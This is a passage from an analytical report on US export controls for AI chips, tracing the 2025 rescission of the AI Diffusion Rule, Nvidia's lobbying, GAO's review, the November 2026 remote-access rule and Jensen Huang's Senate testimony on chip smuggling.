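Anthropic wanted to keep the rule but reduce its low-volume limit. OpenAI, in its March proposals for the administration's AI plan, would have kept three groups of countries but made it easier to join the top one. Reuters reported on 29 April that some officials were considering replacing the three groups with agreements with individual governments, and cutting the low-volume limit from about 1,700 H100s to 500. The lower limit was close to what Anthropic wanted, and would have made the rule stricter for small buyers.

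### The announcement

The Commerce Department announced the rescission in a press release on 13 May. It said the rule would have stifled innovation by burdening companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. The text of the regulations did not change that day, but the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. Commerce promised a replacement but, as the law firm Baker McKenzie noted, gave no date or indication of what it would contain.

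BIS issued three guidance documents at the same time.

The first concerned Huawei's Ascend chips. BIS presumed that the 910B, 910C and 910D had probably been made in breach of US export controls, because Chinese companies rely on American software or machinery to design and produce such chips. Under General Prohibition 10, anyone who knowingly buys, sells, finances or uses an item involved in a violation can also commit a violation. Companies could still obtain a chip purely to test it. Commerce's original press release went further, describing the use of Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" as a violation. Commerce later softened this to a warning about the risks.

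The second was a policy statement on training AI models for Chinese companies. A supplier might need a licence to provide chips to a cloud company that it knew would train models for a customer headquartered in China, and an American might need one even to support the work. But this applied only if the supplier or the American also knew that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The AI Diffusion Rule's warning to cloud providers had no such condition. A Chinese company that rented chips in Malaysia to train a commercial chatbot would have had less to worry about after 13 May. But BIS reserved the right to put foreign companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, for helping to train AI models for military use, even if they had broken no rule.

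The third was advice on diversion. BIS listed warning signs, among them a customer that started buying after October 2022, one whose address is a virtual office, and one that won't disclose where the chips will be installed. It advised sellers to check who owned the customer, when it was founded, and whether its data centre had the infrastructure to run what it was ordering. These are sensible checks against the shell companies that CNAS described, but BIS relied on sellers to make them, and there was no longer a cap to limit exports if the checks failed.

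Two of the three documents increased what was expected of Nvidia and its customers. The other, on Huawei, helped Nvidia by warning foreign buyers against the main alternative to its chips. It also weakened the argument that export limits would send those buyers to Huawei, because they would now risk breaking American law by going there.

### Two days before the deadline

Exporters were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May, so Commerce had to act before then if it wanted to prevent that. The deadline is enough to explain an announcement in the second week of May. But 13 May was also the first day of Trump's tour of the Gulf, where chips were a large part of the agenda.

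In Riyadh, Nvidia announced that it would sell 18,000 GB300 chips to Humain, a new Saudi state-backed AI company. By CSIS's conversion, the rule allowed Saudi Arabia about 13,200 GB300s over three years, so this order alone would have exceeded the basic cap. The sale could still have been possible if the kingdom had doubled its cap by agreement or Humain had obtained validated status. The Emirati plans were much larger. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for the technology company G42. If these were GB300s, G42's share for a single year would have exceeded the roughly 85,000 that a national validated end user could have installed in one country by the end of 2027.

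Agreements of that size could not have gone ahead under the rule as written, so the negotiators would have needed either an exemption or the rule's rescission.

### Did Nvidia's lobbying bring about the decision?

Nvidia wanted the rule withdrawn and lobbied the departments that could withdraw it, the president was happy to see its chief executive, and the rule was withdrawn. The company therefore probably had some influence, but this doesn't show that the outcome would have been different without it.

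The H20 is the best available comparison. That April, Nvidia had the same lobbyists, the same access to Trump and much more immediate money at stake, yet the administration restricted the chip. Access to Trump was therefore not enough, and differences between the two cases point to other causes for the rescission. The H20 went to China, and hawks in both parties wanted tighter controls on sales to China. The AI Diffusion Rule limited sales to friendly countries, and almost everyone else opposed it too, including people in the cloud industry, the Senate and foreign governments.

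The stated reasons are a weak guide to how officials reached the decision, because a press release only has to justify the decision. The complaint about burdens on companies resembles Finkle's post, but it also resembles what Oracle said and most of what the Trump administration wrote about its predecessor's regulations. The complaint about second-tier countries is closer to what Microsoft and the Europeans had been saying.

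Diplomacy explains the scale of the Gulf agreements better than anything else, and it may explain why officials dropped the rule before they had a replacement. But it can't be fully separated from Nvidia's interests, because the chips Trump's negotiators could offer were mostly Nvidia's.

Officials may not have needed much persuading. On his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI and ordered a review of export controls. But the administration does not seem to have been set on scrapping the rule from the start. It could have postponed the compliance date in February but waited until May, and at the end of April it was reportedly still considering a version with a lower limit for small buyers. Lobbying during this period could have mattered, though less to whether the rule survived intact than to whether officials amended or rescinded it. Nvidia most likely reinforced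 a push that would probably have ended the caps anyway. How much it contributed to the choice of full rescission is unknown.

Internal papers could settle much of this. If a Commerce or National Security Council memo from February already recommended rescission, Nvidia's spring lobbying mattered little. If a draft kept the three groups of countries until 30 April and dropped them just after Huang's visit, that would suggest the lobbying did matter, especially if the new wording came from the company. Records of the talks with Saudi Arabia and the Emirates would show whether their governments made ending the caps a condition. Notes of Huang's conversations with Trump, or sworn testimony from Lutnick, Kessler or Teter, would at least establish whether Nvidia's leaders asked in person for the rule to be withdrawn, and what answer they got.

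## What replaced the rule, and what Nvidia's leaders said

On 7 May 2025, a Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed that the department would replace the AI Diffusion Rule, and Nvidia welcomed the rule's end the same day. A company spokesperson said revoking the rule gave America a once-in-a-generation chance to lead a new industrial revolution, create well-paid jobs and reduce the trade deficit.

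In Taipei later that month, around the time of the Computex trade fair, Huang told reporters that the assumptions behind the rule had proved "fundamentally flawed", because the rule treated the United States as the only possible supplier of AI technology. He thought Washington should replace it with a policy that spread American technology as quickly as possible. He also called the export controls on China a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent over four years.

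That fall is weak evidence about the AI Diffusion Rule, because Nvidia lost the sales under the earlier restrictions on China and no country had ever reached one of the rule's caps. The fall does show that Chinese customers will buy other chips when they can't get Nvidia's, the kind of switching Nvidia had warned about.

Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He said that one of Nvidia's newest systems weighed nearly two tons, so nobody could carry it off in a pocket or a backpack, and that customers policed themselves because they wanted to keep buying. But Singapore had already charged three men in a case involving $390 million worth of servers. A smuggler who buys through a front company also doesn't need to hide a two-ton machine, because a freight company will deliver it.

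### The draft of February 2026

Commerce had promised to formally rescind the rule and replace it. The government's regulatory agenda soon listed an entry called "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", according to the Federal Register. But by the end of 2025, Commerce had neither formally rescinded the rule nor replaced it.

The first new regulation concerned China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips, which made sales of Nvidia's H200 possible. The text on the Federal Register site limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the volume shipped to customers in the United States.

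On 26 February, Commerce sent a draft rule on worldwide chip exports to the White House for review. Bloomberg and Reuters described its contents in early March. It would have required American approval for almost all exports of AI chips, with conditions that depended on the size of the installation:

- Up to about 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, a buyer would have had a simple review or an exemption.
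- Larger installations would have faced stricter checks, such as advance clearance and visits by American officials.
- For about 200,000 chips or more, the buyer's government would have had to give security assurances and invest in AI in the United States.

The investment condition would have turned the kind of bargain Trump had struck in the Gulf into a general requirement for the largest projects.

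Industry critics called the draft "diffusion 2.0" because it brought back worldwide licensing and made the conditions stricter as orders grew. But its quantity limits were much looser than the Biden rule's. The old low-volume exception covered fewer than 500 GB300s a year, about half the upper limit of the draft's lowest band, and the old basic country cap was equivalent to about 13,200 GB300s. Nvidia's sale of 18,000 chips to Humain would have fallen in the draft's middle band. Close allies would have been worse off under the draft because it gave them no general exemption from licensing.

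Commerce withdrew the draft on 13 March, 15 days after submitting it. The AI Diffusion Rule therefore remained in the Code of Federal Regulations, but staff were under instructions not to enforce it.

### GAO's decision

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, had asked GAO in November 2025 whether the May announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to send new rules to both houses of Congress and to GAO before they take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use a fast procedure to disapprove a rule. A disapproval resolution voids the rule if the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto.

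GAO answered on 12 May 2026, treating separately two things that Commerce had announced together. It found that the planned rescission was not yet a final action, because Commerce had not taken the steps needed to repeal a regulation. In one version of its press release, Commerce said it had "announced" a rescission, and in another that it had "initiated" one. Commerce told GAO that the rule would stay in the Code until the department finished the rulemaking process.

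But GAO found that the policy of non-enforcement was a rule because it applied to every exporter, had future effect, and changed policy. Commerce objected that this too was only a preliminary step, citing a federal appeals court's test for when an agency's action is final. GAO replied that the test determines when a private party can sue an agency, not when Congress can review what an agency does. It also found that the order to staff was not preliminary, since Commerce had not published it as a draft or asked for comments on it.

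Commerce also argued that agencies may decide how to use their enforcement staff. The law exempts rules about an agency's own procedures if they don't substantially affect anyone else's rights or obligations. GAO had applied this exemption in 2024 to the Education Department's decision to give student loan borrowers a year free of the usual penalties. The borrowers still owed their payments and interest kept accruing, so their obligations had not changed. GAO reasoned that Commerce, by contrast, was acting as if the licensing requirements no longer existed. Commerce had weakened its case by telling GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

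The distinction is convincing, because a promise to pursue no violations lets every exporter ignore the law, whereas choosing which violations to pursue first leaves the law as it was. But the decision had little immediate effect. BIS still did not enforce the rule, and according to the law firm Pillsbury, it had not sent the announcement to Congress or said whether it would. A resolution of disapproval would also have needed Trump's signature, or enough votes to override his veto.

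The law firm Pillsbury advised companies to keep checking transactions against the AI Diffusion Rule, because the government has five years to bring a case under the export control law. A company that shipped chips without the required licence in June 2025 could in theory face a case until June 2030, under a different administration. It would have a good argument that it had relied on Commerce's public announcement, but a press release might not excuse a breach of a regulation. Nvidia and its customers therefore got the practical relief they wanted in May 2025, but not the legal certainty of a repeal.

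### Whether non-enforcement left a gap

Non-enforcement also created doubt about an older restriction on sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China. Since November 2023, a supplier had needed a licence to sell H100s to, for example, a Malaysian subsidiary of a company based in China. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), this requirement was originally in section 744.23(a)(3) of the export regulations, and the AI Diffusion Rule moved it to section 742.6.

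An exporter could therefore argue that the requirement had lapsed, because it had been moved into a rule that Commerce had told its staff not to enforce. BIS rejected this reading in guidance dated 31 May 2026, which said that the 2023 requirement still applied to these subsidiaries anywhere in the world. Crowell & Moring said the guidance closed an ambiguity that the rollback had created.

BIS had the better reading. The regulations required a licence for the Malaysian subsidiary both before and after the AI Diffusion Rule amended them. The gap appears only if one accepts the rule's deletion of the old paragraph but ignores the text that replaced it. Nobody had announced plans to exempt Chinese subsidiaries from the controls. But Commerce caused the confusion, since a formal repeal in 2025 could have restored the old paragraph. For a year, companies had to work out from a press release which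 parts of the 2025 rule still applied.

### What the November 2026 rule removed and kept

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the text of a new regulation in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own rule. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* placed the rule in the context of Huang's resignation the week before. The resignation may have affected the timing, but it can't explain the rule's origin, because Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* had reported in August that officials were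 preparing a "cut-down AI diffusion rule".

The Bureau of Industry and Security's regulation, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), repealed the worldwide licence requirement and, with it, the country caps. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the regulation also removed several licence exceptions and the control on model weights.

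BIS kept two parts of the AI Diffusion Rule. One is the exception that lets companies ship chips for manufacturing. The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, which brings chips made abroad with American technology under US export law. Nvidia's chips are largely made in Taiwan, so this provision lets the US government control a shipment from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian data centre even if the chips never enter the United States.

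Morrison Foerster explained that with the worldwide requirement gone, the earlier licence requirements for groups of countries returned, including those for parts of the Middle East and Central Asia. BIS then added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where it saw a high risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the State Department or the White House. BIS also warned that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or lose standing in the export control system.

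Companies headquartered in the United States do not need a licence for chips going to the five countries, as long as the exporter reports the shipments. This is more generous to them than the AI Diffusion Rule was. Oracle, for instance, no longer faces the 7 per cent limit in Malaysia and can install as many chips there as it can buy, as long as it does not rent too much of their capacity to Chinese companies. A Malaysian competitor needs a licence for the same chips.

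### Computing power for Chinese customers

The other main part of the rule deals with chips that never go to China. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore legally rent chips abroad, which the AI Diffusion Rule had restricted only indirectly. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concluded that dropping the Diffusion Rule had apparently reopened the loophole.

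Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The rule does not declare that renting out a chip is an export. The 12 million TPP threshold equals about 760 H100s, at 15,824 TPP each, or about 200 GB300s by CSIS's conversion. Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72, so three full racks would exceed the threshold.

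Morrison Foerster noted that a company can't avoid the control by splitting the work between sites, because BIS counts linked data centres together if they share resources as a single system. It also noted that the control applies to chips already installed. If a data centre in Warsaw bought H100s for Polish customers and later rented 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, it would then need a licence. Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide applications case by case.

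The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what users of a shop or social network see next. ByteDance could presumably keep using rented chips abroad to select videos for TikTok, but its suppliers would need a licence if it used the chips to train a large language model. The same chips can do both jobs, so a data centre would have to know what its customer was running.

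The old caps and the new threshold are both measured in TPP. But the caps limited how many chips a country or company could install, regardless of who used them, while the threshold limits how much computing power Chinese companies can use, wherever the chips are. Comparing particular cases is therefore more useful than comparing the numbers.

| Case | AI Diffusion Rule, as written | November 2026 rule |
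|---|---|---|
| Polish company installs 10,000 H100s in Warsaw for European customers | Licence under the country cap, or validated status | No licence |
| American company installs 10,000 H100s in Malaysia | Licence under the country cap, or validated status | No licence, but the exporter reports the sale |
| Malaysian company installs 10,000 H100s in Malaysia | Licence under the country cap, or validated status | Licence, with no country cap |
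| Data centre in Warsaw rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company | Mainly restricted for training the most advanced models | Licence, unless for recommender systems |

For most of the world, the result is close to what Nvidia asked for. Poland, India and Switzerland no longer face a cap, and American technology can spread there without a licence. But the new rule is stricter than the old one on renting chips to Chinese companies, and the five countries it singles out include Malaysia and Singapore, where diversion was a central concern. It also costs Nvidia's customers business. The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Some of that could return if BIS grants licences.

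Nvidia responded by warning its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits, according to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026). This warning was about practical compliance, whereas the company had attacked the AI Diffusion Rule politically.

### Huang's testimony on smuggling

Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026, and the board reinstated him 11 days later under pressure from Trump. On 3 December he testified to the Senate Banking Committee and told its chairman, Tim Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

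In Taipei, Huang had cited the size of Nvidia's systems as a reason to doubt that anyone was smuggling them. He now said that people were smuggling whole computers, and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026), he said Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build machines with them and sell the machines to data centres and cloud providers.

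Huang's written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), went further on this point: "no company alone can stop smuggling. It is too complex." In 2025 he had said that customers monitored themselves. Now he called for industry and government to work together, and described new measures at Nvidia, including a chief compliance officer, a board committee on export controls and a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. He still argued that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology. But he added that America should have the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country, which was similar to the aim of the AI Diffusion Rule.

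He testified that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China or would do so. This claim is narrower than the one he made in Taipei, because it covers only what Nvidia believed about its customers and leaves open what happened to the chips.

The senators focused on Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore that had bought Nvidia's chips. US investigators suspect it of diverting some of them to China. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, also reported suspicions that Megaspeed had sold Chinese companies remote access to chips. The two allegations differ in law because, before November 2026, a company could legally rent out chips in Singapore but needed a licence to send them to China. Megaspeed and Nvidia both deny wrongdoing.

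Warren accused Huang of misleading the public and investors with his earlier statements that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion. "It was not a lie," he replied, according to Mollman, adding that he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips. That answers only part of the accusation, because Huang had denied in Taipei that there was evidence of any diversion, and the Singapore prosecution was public by then. His statement was therefore wrong whether or not Megaspeed diverted chips, although that does not prove he knew it was wrong.

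Better estimates have since made the denial look worse. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis says its data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly a million chips, or fewer if many were newer models that use more power. That count is above Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents for 2024 and 2025, but within its range. The two figures may cover different periods and mixes of chips, so they agree only on the rough scale.

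In May 2025, Huang said in Taipei that there was no evidence of diversion. What he knew then depends partly on when Nvidia's staff visited a customer, Megaspeed. He told the senators that Nvidia became suspicious when Megaspeed would not let its staff look inside some boxed servers during the visit, and that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, then put the company on a no-ship list. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, within weeks of Huang's remarks. If the visit took place before those remarks, Nvidia already had reason to suspect a customer when he made them, though Huang himself may not have heard about it. A later visit would have no bearing on what he believed in May.
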